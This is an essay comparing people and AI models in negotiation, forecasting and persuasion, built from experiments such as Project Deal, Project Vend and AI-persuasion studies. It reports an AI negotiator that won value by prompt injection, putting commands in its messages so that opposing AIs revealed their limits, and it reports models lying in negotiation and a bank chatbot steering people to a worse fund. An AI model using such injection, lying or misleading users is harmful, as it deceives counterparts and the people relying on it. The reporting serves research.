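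The union exercise gives an idea of how much value people miss. Steinel and colleagues gave it, along with a similar exercise about selling a building, to 68 pairs of German students. In their first negotiation, the pairs reached an average total of about 6,330 points, which is less than a third of the way from the even split to the best trade. (This counts the six pairs that failed to agree as having scored 4,400.)

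Misunderstanding is one cause, but De Dreu notes that negotiators who fear being exploited may also keep their priorities to themselves. If the union admits that it cares most about salary, the employer may demand more in return for raising it. Keeping quiet can be sensible for each side, but it makes the best trade harder to find.

Students may also be worse at this than professionals, although *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which trained students performed about as well as professional negotiators. Experienced people also share some of the same biases. A negotiator who hopes for 100, would accept 60 and is offered 80 can see the offer as a gain of 20 or a loss of 20. People reject offers more often when they see them as losses. De Dreu reports that political scientists have found this effect in negotiations among diplomats, including experienced ones, though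 this doesn't show how much joint gain diplomats miss.

### What practice teaches

Experience helps with some parts of negotiation but not others. Thompson (1990) found in *The Influence of Experience on Negotiation Performance* that people who had practised trading across issues could use the skill in different negotiations. They improved only if their practice tasks contained something to trade, and they remained poor at noticing interests they shared with the other side. Knowing the other negotiator made no difference.

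Steinel and colleagues tested practice and advice separately. The advice was three tips: don't assume the other person's gain is your loss, ask what matters most to them, and tell them what matters most to you. The last column of the table below shows how far each group moved from the even split towards the best trade.

| Group | First negotiation | Last negotiation | Share of joint gain in the last |
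|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 6,200 | 6,550 | 40% |
| Advice only | – | 6,590 | 41% |
| Practice, then advice | 6,250 | 7,250 | 69% |

The group that only practised improved by 350 points, which could easily be chance. The group that practised and then received advice improved by 1,000 points and finished in under six minutes on average, while the others took more than nine. Advice alone led more pairs to exchange some information about their priorities (90%, compared with about half of the pairs without advice), but it did not reliably improve their deals. Each group had only 20 to 24 pairs, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from practice or advice alone.

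One likely reason negotiators learn so little from practice is that they find out what they got but not what they could have got. A union that settles for 2,800 points doesn't learn that 4,000 was possible. The feedback is fast but leaves out the most useful part, so negotiation only partly meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning from experience.

Other experiments that Steinel and colleagues review support this explanation. In Thompson and DeHarpport's experiment, people who negotiated a series of different tasks improved only if they received feedback after each round. Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven found that pairs improved after watching a video of a negotiation that reached the best possible trade, or after reading two short cases about trading across issues. Pairs who had no training between their two negotiations did not improve. But some people whose feedback gave them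 full information about the other side's interests still failed to see that its priorities were different from theirs.

So novices' poor results partly reflect a lack of training. Zhu and colleagues tested 23 pairs of students who had taken a negotiation course at an elite American business school. The pairs reached 87% of the best possible total in a job negotiation with several issues. That is less impressive than it sounds, because 0% on this scale means no deal. If no deal is worth nothing, even splitting every issue down the middle in the union exercise would score 70%.

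### People and AI in the same tests

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), Qian, Zhu and colleagues had 216 Americans, two language models and a purpose-built program play the same trading game. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, trading it to the second player creates 70 cents of value. Each player proposes three swaps, which the others accept or refuse, and the players cannot talk to each other. The human players received their gains from one of their two games in cash.

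In the three-colour version of the game, the groups of people obtained 59% of the largest possible total gain, and the groups of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, obtained 62%. The second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did worse than people, obtaining 42–45% across the versions.

People and GPT-4o reached nearly the same total in different ways. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, which looks fair but ignores what the chips are worth. GPT-4o often offered several chips for one. Other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted these offers, but the model often traded away chips it later needed for a better swap.

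The purpose-built program did best, at 74–80%. It is a Bayesian agent, meaning that it assigns a probability to each set of values the other players might have and updates these probabilities after every decision. It then proposes the swap with the highest expected gain:

$$\text{expected gain} = P(\text{someone accepts}) \times \text{own gain if someone does}.$$

A swap that gains 50 cents and has a 90% chance of acceptance is worth 45 cents on this measure. One that gains $2 and has a 30% chance is worth 60 cents, so the program ranks it higher even though the others will probably refuse. Players often refused the program's proposals.

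The program's score suggests that people could have obtained much of what they missed. A score of 100% isn't a fair expectation, because no way of bargaining can guarantee the best total when values are private and players can gain by hiding them, as Qian and colleagues point out. The program's task was also easier, because it assumes that others will accept any swap that benefits them, and it played only against copies of itself, which do. People might refuse a swap they find unfair. People and GPT-4o also played only against their own kind, so the study doesn't show who would have come out ahead in a mixed game. GPT-4o's generosity might have put it at a large disadvantage against humans.

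Zhu and colleagues had business students bargain by typed message with GPT-5, a model from 2025, in two tasks. In the first, the student was selling a property to GPT-5, and they negotiated only the price. Over 68 sessions, GPT-5 captured 60% of the gap between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay. Because GPT-5 was always the buyer, some of its advantage may have come from that role.

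The second task was to negotiate a job offer with several issues, and the students had just had a lesson on trading across issues. Over 40 sessions, they captured 54% and GPT-5 captured 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5 had help too, from added software that made it track what the other side wanted and plan each round.

Pairs of AI negotiators also took the job test on which the student pairs had scored 87%. GPT-5 scored 96% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80%. With the planning software, Claude scored 90%, and none of the 13 models tested was significantly worse than the students. AI companies have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

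*LLM Rationalis?*, which compares people with four language models, is less favourable to AI. It reports that people adapt to the situation and work out the other side's position, while the models open at the limit of what the other side could accept, however weak their own position is. This is evidence more about how the models bargain than about how good their deals are.

At least for GPT-5, the results against trained students don't fit the relative reading of the bound, on which AI does worse than people. But these tests remove one of the two obstacles in real diplomacy, because negotiators get a score sheet showing exactly what every deal is worth to them. A real union has to work out how much coverage its members would give up for higher pay, and a foreign ministry has to judge whether the other government will keep its word.

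The tests also end after one deal, so lying has no later consequences. Zhu and colleagues used an AI judge to identify lies in negotiations between AI models, and it put the lie rate at about 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more of the value. Diplomats, who meet the same people for years, might lose more from lying than they gain.

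### Contests between AI negotiators

Much of the research on AI negotiators has no human on either side. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest example, a competition in which each entrant wrote instructions for an AI negotiator. Every negotiator faced every other one in three tasks: selling a chair, renting a home and agreeing the terms of a job. They all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the contest compared instructions. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the final count as 182,812, with 286 people writing instructions.

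In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports that negotiators told to be warm reached agreement more often, and so earned more overall in the tasks that allowed joint gain. Many entrants had expected a ruthless negotiator to win. In the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm negotiators earned less and dominant ones earned more, but being dominant risked getting no deal.

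Before making any offer, the overall winner worked out its goals, the point at which it would walk away, and the other side's likely interests, as textbooks advise. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked near the top for both creating value and claiming it.

The negotiator that claimed the most value used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that made opposing AIs reveal what they would accept. A person would probably recognise such a message as improper, but language models are built to follow instructions. People have manipulated an AI shopkeeper as well. However, opponents rated this negotiator among the least pleasant 4% to deal with, which ruined its overall ranking.

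People also negotiated against the AI negotiators in the competition. By the first version of the paper, 259 people had taken part in 1,550 of these negotiations, and Vaccaro and colleagues were still collecting data. People and AIs formed fairly similar impressions of their counterparts, with a correlation of 0.54, but the paper doesn't report which got better deals.

It's also unclear how well results from negotiations between AIs carry over to people. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, call the existing evidence mixed. Negotiation theory recommends being both warm and assertive, which people find hard to sustain. Vaccaro and Curhan see a possible advantage for AI here, because it can stay warm and assertive through a whole negotiation, even when the other side is hostile.

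Friendly talk is also associated with success among human players of *Diplomacy*, a game in which seven players negotiate in private and may break their promises. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used an AI to label the messages from about 4,000 human games for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more territory in that year of the game. The correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24, so even the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

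Players who are already winning may have more to talk about. Even among players who held the same amount of territory, winners used more of these tactics than losers, but that doesn't prove the talk helped them win.

Li and colleagues then gave three small language models 1,000 situations from the human games and had them write the next message. The models' style differed from the human players', especially in how they offered reassurance and personal thoughts. Training on messages from successful human players brought the models closer to the human style. But the models never played a game, so we don't know whether writing more like a person would help them win. Meta's *Diplomacy* program Cicero had already competed successfully against people in 2022, so these three small models don't show the limit of AI's ability at the game.

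### When people hand their bargaining to AI

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of the company's AI, Claude, traded real belongings for real money on behalf of 69 employees. Anthropic gave each employee a budget of $100, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The copies then negotiated with one another for a week, with no human involvement, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

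Anthropic secretly ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four markets, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Because this assignment was random, differences in the results can fairly safely be attributed to the model.

People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was only $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

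The people represented mostly didn't notice. They rated the two models' deals about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. They had seen the results from all four markets before answering.

This is the same gap in feedback that keeps people from learning to negotiate. Someone who sells a bike for $38 sees a satisfied buyer, but not whether they could have got more. People could therefore hand over more and more of their bargaining to AI without being able to tell how well it does. The experiment was small, though, and Anthropic's employees may trust its products more than other people would.

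Telling Claude to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices or to the chance of a sale. In the international competition, instructions mattered a lot, but entrants had time to test and refine them.

A stronger model doesn't always get the better deal either. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer negotiated a supply contract with a seller who knew less about demand. Stronger models did create more value and avoid blunders. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19% of the time, while the strongest group never did.

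But how the value was split depended more reliably on which company had made the model. When identical models negotiated with each other, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's best model was highly capable, but it was the weakest seller against other companies' models. Project Deal used only Anthropic's models, so it couldn't have shown differences between companies.

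All the models were slow to agree, taking about three rounds when the theoretical benchmark for this game was 1.25. Where delay reduced the value of a deal, it lost them between 21% and 34% of the value available.

### When being able to concede is a weakness

More ability can even make a negotiator weaker. *When will AI surpass us at being limited?* (Grace, 2026) starts from the familiar fact that having fewer options can help in bargaining. Suppose a seller would accept $400 for a machine that is worth $600 to the buyer. If the buyer can prove that her employer won't let her spend more than $420, the seller has to take $420 or lose the sale. A buyer with no limit can't do this, because the seller knows she could pay more.

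Grace extends the idea to trust. Promises are valuable partly because honourable people find it hard to break them, so a being that could break any promise would find it harder to make a binding commitment. People also judge one another by facial expressions they can't fully control and habits they can't easily change. An AI that completely controls its outward behaviour, or can switch to a different personality, gives others less to judge it by. People may therefore refuse deals with a very capable AI that they would accept from a person.

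This supports the bound in an unexpected way, since AI might bargain badly because of what it can do. But an AI's users can restore some of the missing limits. For example, a company can cap what its purchasing agent may spend, which works if the other side can check that the cap is real. The tactic is risky for anyone, because if the seller's agent has an equally firm minimum of $450, the two can't make a deal that would have benefited both. People also can't distrust an AI for being capable unless they realise how capable it is, and the participants in Project Deal mostly couldn't tell whether the stronger or the weaker model had bargained for them.

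## Do experts fail for lack of skill, or because the world is unpredictable?

The best AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters, and GPT-5 bargains about as well as trained business students. Whether AI will go on to far outperform people depends on why experts make mistakes. If they misjudge politics because they lack skill, a more skilled AI could see what they miss and exploit it. But if the cause is that politics is unpredictable, AI will face the same limit and gain no decisive edge over them.

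Experts fail for both reasons, in proportions that vary by field. Negotiators who split every issue evenly fail for lack of skill, because a better deal exists and anyone with both sides' score sheets can calculate it. In political forecasting, nobody can calculate the right answer, so it is much harder to tell how much of the error is avoidable.

### Why nobody can see the limit

The two parts of a forecaster's expected Brier score match the two causes of error, unpredictability and lack of skill. With $p$ for the event's true probability and $f$ for the forecast, the score is

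$$\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{(f-p)^2}_{\text{avoidable error}}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.7. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and scores 0.21 on average. Someone who knows nothing about the event and says 0.5 scores $0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25$, which is only 0.04 worse. The other 0.21 is irreducible error, which no available skill or information could remove. Headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance, therefore can't be large on questions like this one.

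However, nobody observes $p$, because an election happens only once and we see only which side wins. Even a long record doesn't reveal the true probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 events, and 70 of them happen. Each event may have had a 70% chance, or 70 may have been certain and 30 impossible, and she couldn't tell which were which. Her score is 0.21 either way, but in the second case a better-informed forecaster could have scored 0.

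What counts as irreducible therefore depends on the information available. Imagine that public evidence puts the chance of an invasion at 70%, and that a spy then obtains a secret cable. Two times out of three, such a cable raises the chance to 95%, and otherwise it lowers it to 20%. The spy's expected score is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.95 \times 0.05) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.20 \times 0.80) = 0.085.$$

More than half of the public's seemingly irreducible error (0.125 of 0.21) came from not having read the cable. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes the extreme case in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. A god with complete foreknowledge would give every event a probability of 0% or 100%.

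The relevant information for comparing people and AI is whatever either could realistically get and use. This includes much that people have no time to read, such as the Ethiopian election results in Amharic that Preseen's system processed, but not a decision that a dictator hasn't made yet.

### The case for a shared ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor expect many fields to have a high irreducible error, with human performance already "essentially near that limit". They accept that computers easily beat people at chess, but they attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most real-world work. Where a job does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest.

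This reasoning underlies their predictions about geopolitical forecasting and about persuading people to act against their own interest. They expect highly capable people to keep up with AI, ideally working in a team with some simple automated tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions need to be more precise. People have some well-known minor weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion, and it is unclear how much to allow for them. If an AI won a forecasting contest only because its probabilities were better calibrated, the two sides could disagree about whether that counted against the predictions.

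In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made the broader argument that many real systems are chaotic, which means that tiny differences in the starting point grow until they dominate the outcome. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, a forecaster who measures today's weather twice as accurately can see two days further ahead, but one who measures it a thousand times as accurately gains only about 20 days. Far enough ahead, even the most elaborate model does no better than the seasonal average.

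Barak and Edelman expect the same pattern in economics and politics, where many people react to one another over long periods. They conclude that AI will have its biggest advantages in work that someone can judge as soon as it is finished, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. They think extra intelligence soon stops helping when setting a company's or a country's strategy for the next decade, so an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

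Barak and Edelman also cite a comparison of Swedish army entrance test scores across occupations. They observe that engineering, law and medicine seem to demand more cognitive skill than politics or running a company, although the leaders earn more. They argue that if quick thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, but they don't.

That inference is weak. Suppose a chief executive has to be in the top tenth of the population for each of intelligence, charm and stamina, and that these traits are unrelated. Only one person in 1,000 would qualify, but most of them would be well below the top 0.1% for intelligence, even though the job requires high intelligence. The Swedish scores also cover only the human range, so they are a poor guide to what a mind far outside that range could do.

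Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, objected to Barak and Edelman's use of chaos theory. The result they rely on applies to systems that stay within fixed bounds, as the weather does. Such a system settles into a stable long-run pattern, and knowing where it started stops being useful. But resources and technology have no upper limit on any scale that matters here. Economic growth has gone on for a long time without settling down, so a planner who gains an advantage today may still benefit from it decades later.

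Barak replied that a simple rule predicts the growth well enough, and that what remains is mostly noise, which complicated models handle worse than simple ones. This is reasonable for prediction, since Tetlock's experts were less accurate than a rule that assumed the recent past would continue. It is less convincing for planning, because planners can correct course along the way, so a more skilled planner will still do better even when individual events can't be forecast.

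The two also disagreed about whether leadership is a general skill. Barak pointed out that Steve Jobs made Apple the largest company in the world but failed with NeXT, which he also led, so his success may have depended on the situation as much as on his talent. Kosoy answered that one could tell such a story about anything. A mathematician may prove a brilliant theorem and then get nowhere with the next problem, but few people would conclude that mathematical talent doesn't exist.

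### How much headroom is left in forecasting?

Even if forecasting has a limit, people may be far from it. The AI Futures Project grants that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. It suggests that a sceptic would have placed the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at individual superforecasters in 2010 and at teams of superforecasters in 2020. Better forecasters or better methods overtook the first two. This history is a reason to distrust confident claims that forecasters have reached the limit, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is. The project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, and more likely to be near its limit than, say, energy generation.

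*AI is Not Normal Technology* gives cases in which something other than speed had held people back. Human methods of predicting the shapes of proteins levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and then the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The paper's author doubts that we can tell how random the world is while we understand so little of it. AlphaFold is good evidence that people can mistake the limits of their own methods for limits on what can be predicted. But laboratories can check a protein's shape, so AlphaFold's success is weak evidence about how predictable a war is.

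Daniel Reeves argues in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (July 2026) that AI forecasting has a low ceiling. He thinks most of what people want to predict is about as hard to predict as next month's weather. A study he and his colleagues published in 2010 compared prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models for American football, baseball and film revenues. The markets were only slightly more accurate. Reeves therefore expects AI to become slightly better than the best human forecasters over the next couple of years, but not much better than that.

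Reeves doesn't find this reassuring. *Candy Land* is a children's board game that involves no skill, so no AI will play it better than a child, and nobody would take that as a sign that AI is harmless. Reeves expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things, with forecasting as an exception. If he is right, humans and AI do share a limit in forecasting, but it supports only a small part of the proposed bound.

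In his reply, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best people. In Reeves's study, the markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the simple model's for sport and 6% smaller for films. The football market's gain was still substantial compared with the gain from knowing how good the two teams were. Adding the teams' win-loss records to a model based only on which team was at home improved accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and the market improved it by another 0.4 points.

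Leagues also try to keep sport unpredictable, for example by capping what teams can spend on players. Reeves and his colleagues anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a team that usually won and a team that usually lost. The market's advantage was still small in those games.

Alexander is not convinced, because political questions look so different. In the sports data, the market's Brier score was 0.04 lower than the score for always saying 50%. On Metaculus, where most of the questions he considers are geopolitical, the professionals' score is 0.13 lower. A perfect forecaster would get a gap of 0.04 if the favoured outcome always had a 70% chance, as in the example above, and 0.13 if it always had a chance of about 86%. So these political questions are much more predictable than football games. But the gap only measures how well people already forecast, so we can't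 use it to work out how much better forecasts could get.

To estimate the remainder, Alexander uses a scale on which the language model GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. He then asks where AI would end up if its lead over people resembled one of three earlier advances:

| If AI's lead resembled... | Best possible score | Average forecast for an event that happens, when the market says 50% |
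|---|---|---|
| the lead of prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| the lead of Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, over ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| the lead of chess programs over top human players | 85 | 62% |

The best possible AI would therefore improve on a 50% market price by somewhere between 4 and 12 percentage points. That sounds disappointing, but an average can hide larger moves. Suppose the market gives 50% to many different events, and a well-calibrated AI sorts them into two equal groups, with a 64% chance in one and a 36% chance in the other. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first group, so the AI's average forecast for them is

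$$0.64 \times 0.64 + 0.36 \times 0.36 \approx 0.54.$$

An AI could average 62% by sorting the events into those with a chance of about 75% and those with a chance of about 25%. A defence minister facing several threats that everyone else rates at 50% would find this sorting very useful.

Alexander stresses that his estimates are rough. He guessed some of the inputs, relied on AI for part of the arithmetic, and says the true gain could be much smaller or larger. The chess comparison is particularly doubtful, because chess has no irreducible error from chance events. Results from ForecastBench and FutureEval don't yet show whether he or Reeves is right, since both would expect AI to match top forecasters at some point.

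### Can AI persuade people to act against their own interest?

Persuasion may have a limit too, because some people won't change their minds whatever anyone tells them. Narayanan and Kapoor restrict their prediction to persuasion against self-interest, which they think earlier tests didn't measure. In one study they discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, so they had nothing at stake. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do of their own accord.

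*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined older experiments on persuasion in general and found an average difference close to zero between people and AI. The results varied with the model, the subject and the form of the conversation.

In a much larger experiment since then, AI was clearly more persuasive than human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain discuss political issues by text with either an AI or a paid human, without telling them which. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. On a 100-point scale, they moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about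 an unrelated topic did. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Most of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did not improve significantly. The AI had been sending almost 300 words at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

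The AI's advantage seems to have come from how many factual claims it could fit into a conversation. The total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were giving them false information. So speed matters in at least one of the two fields where Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to do about as well as AI. They could fairly answer that the AI changed more minds without showing a deeper understanding of people.

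In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

None of this involved self-interest. Hackenburg and colleagues came a little closer when they gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Participants were giving up real money, but very little of it, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected this kind of test, in which people give voluntarily to charity.

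Getting people to act may also be different from changing their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a short conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points in the second of two experiments. But the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The AI was mainly getting willing people to act, which is very different from getting people to act against their own interest.

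The closest test so far comes from Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants chose between two imaginary funds that tracked the same share index and differed only in their fees. To see how one fund can be better whatever the market does, suppose fund A charges €1 per purchase and takes 10% of the final value, while fund B charges €5 and takes 4%. For someone who invests €100 at a time, the fees leave

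$$(100-1)\times 0.90 = 89.1 \text{ with A}, \qquad (100-5)\times 0.96 = 91.2 \text{ with B}.$$

The market then multiplies both figures by the same factor, so B is better whether shares rise or fall, though A is better for someone who invests €50 at a time. Few people would work this out on their own, which made advice valuable.

According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), about 64% of participants chose the better fund without advice. The share was about 87% when a chatbot recommended that fund, and only about 34% when it recommended the worse one. Participants were just as easy to mislead when they knew the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice.

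Human advisers who earned a commission also misled people, but less effectively. When both promoted the worse fund, the bank's chatbot lowered the share of good choices by 13.6 percentage points more than the human advisers did. Most of these advisers were ordinary members of the public. In a smaller exploratory comparison, professional financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's effect but were still less effective. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, which was far from the strongest model available, so the study probably understates what AI can do.

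This tests persuasion against self-interest only in the sense that people made a choice they didn't know was bad for them. The chatbot misled them about what was in their interest, and it never had to persuade anyone to accept an obvious loss. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have that harder task in mind, since they worry about whether AI could get people to do something dangerous.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* points to cases that would meet the stricter standard, including suicides linked to chatbots. These cases are serious, but they can't show how often chatbots have this effect or whether they are more effective than a manipulative person.

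People can also become warier of an AI that misleads them. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz while a persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, people accepted it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46% of the time and from paid humans 35% of the time. Claude's overall lead was about 13 points on the first question but shrank by about a point with each further question, mainly because people grew less willing to follow it to wrong answers. Quiz takers sometimes knew the right answer and could tell when the AI was misleading them, but someone taking advice on a 20-year alliance would have far fewer chances to do so.

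The prediction about persuasion therefore looks weaker than the one about forecasting. AI is already better than most paid humans at leading people into choices that hurt them without their realising it. That would be enough for many political purposes, because a voter or an official can be useful to someone else without knowingly accepting a loss.

### Do small gains add up?

Even if AI's lead in forecasting stays small, it could matter a great deal over many decisions. Betting is the simplest case. Suppose a bettor wins a share $p$ of her even-money bets and stakes a fraction $s$ of her wealth on each. Starting from $W_0$, her typical wealth after $n$ bets is

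$$W_n \approx W_0\, e^{\,n\,[\,p\ln(1+s)\,+\,(1-p)\ln(1-s)\,]}.$$

If a bettor wins 52% of the time and stakes 4% of her money on each bet, she will typically be less than 1% ahead after ten bets, and luck will matter far more than skill. After 1,000 bets, she will typically have more than doubled her money.

AI companies are already trying this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a meeting with a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. People who lost money this way are less likely to talk about it, so the story is weak evidence. The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an interview with the head of the forecasting company FutureSearch, discusses why forecasting skill doesn't automatically produce trading profits. One likely reason is that a large bet moves the price against the person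 making it.

Politics rarely offers 1,000 similar bets. A leader makes only a few decisions about war and can't limit the stake in each to 4% of what the country has. A better forecast also helps only if it changes what someone does. A minister who would evacuate an embassy at a 20% risk of attack would also evacuate it at 50% or 62%.

Small gains can also multiply within a single plan, though the plan may still usually fail. Suppose a plan has five independent steps and fails if any of them fails. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds about 3% of the time. If better judgment raised each step's chance to 62%, the plan would succeed about 9% of the time, or roughly three times as often.

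Gains seem most likely to build up where an organisation makes many small decisions and keeps the proceeds. Kosoy's point about growth applies here. A company that earns 7% a year and reinvests it will be 7.6 times as large after 30 years, compared with 4.3 times at 5%, even if neither company can predict how a given year will go. Copies of an AI could also take part in thousands of decisions at once, which even a gifted human forecaster cannot do.

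Alexander also expects that a better forecaster might be better at designing policies and at noticing dangers nobody had thought to ask about, and that each ability would make the others more valuable. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. But an organisation that relies on one model for everything may also repeat the same mistake everywhere. The errors of Tetlock's hedgehogs cancelled out only because the hedgehogs disagreed with one another.

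## Do people and AI fail in the same way against an opponent who adapts?

Two negotiators can earn the same amount on average even if one is far easier to cheat. This is a serious problem for the reply that human experts fail too. GPT-5 bargained about as well as trained business students, but those students were not looking for its weak points. If AI has more weak points than people, or if opponents can find them more easily, equal averages would make it look stronger than it is.

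### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Ben wins one unit from Anna if the sides match, and Anna wins one unit from Ben if they differ. Suppose Anna shows heads 60% of the time. If Ben chooses at random, he matches her half the time and they both break even. If he notices her habit and always shows heads, he wins 60% of the rounds and loses 40%, so Anna loses an average of 0.2 units a round.

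Now suppose Carla takes Anna's place and shows heads every time. Like Anna, she breaks even on average against a random opponent. But once Ben notices, she loses a full unit every round.

Exploitability is how much a player loses to an opponent who has found that player's best counter-strategy. Let $u(\sigma,b)$ be the average result of a player who uses strategy $\sigma$ against an opponent who uses $b$, and let $v$ be the best average result that any strategy can guarantee. Then

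$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = v - \min_b u(\sigma,b).$$

In matching pennies, $v$ is 0. A player who shows heads with probability $p$, independently each round, has an exploitability of $|2p-1|$, which is 0.2 for Anna, 1 for Carla and 0 for someone who tosses the coin. The best male tennis players come close to 0 when they choose which side to serve to.

An opponent can exploit a weakness only after finding it. Over 25 rounds, luck alone typically moves the share of heads by about 10 percentage points, as much as Anna's habit does. Over 100 rounds, luck moves it by about five points, so Ben needs roughly 100 rounds before he can be fairly confident that the habit is real. If Anna changes her habits every 50 rounds, he may never identify one in time to exploit it.

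Real opponents rarely find the perfect counter-strategy, so a person's losses to them give only a minimum estimate of how much that person can be exploited. For example, a negotiator may have avoided large losses only because no opponent has tried hard to exploit them.

### How easily people are fooled

Lying is one of the simplest ways to exploit someone in a negotiation, and people are poor at noticing it. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Police officers, judges and psychologists do no better than students.

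Suppose a buyer with this level of skill hears 1,000 claims from sellers, 100 of which are lies. She doubts 47 of the lies and 351 of the 900 true claims. About 12% of the claims she doubts are lies, hardly better than the 10% she would get by doubting claims at random.

However, the people in these studies had to judge on the spot, without special aids or training. A buyer in a real deal can ask for documents, phone a previous customer or hold back payment until the goods arrive. The 54% figure therefore measures how well people spot a lie by listening, and is a much weaker guide to how much money they lose.

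Americans reported losing about $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. The total leaves out unreported losses and doesn't show how many attempts failed, so it can't be used to calculate how often people are fooled and compare that rate with AI's.

### How easily people have fooled AI shopkeepers

The best-known record of people trying to outwit an AI in business comes from Project Vend. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. Almost all the customers were Anthropic employees.

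Employees talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes and giving some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again, and the shop lost money.

Some of Claudius's losses came from mistakes that would hurt a shop even if all its customers were honest. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. Claudius did resist some kinds of pressure, refusing to supply sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances.

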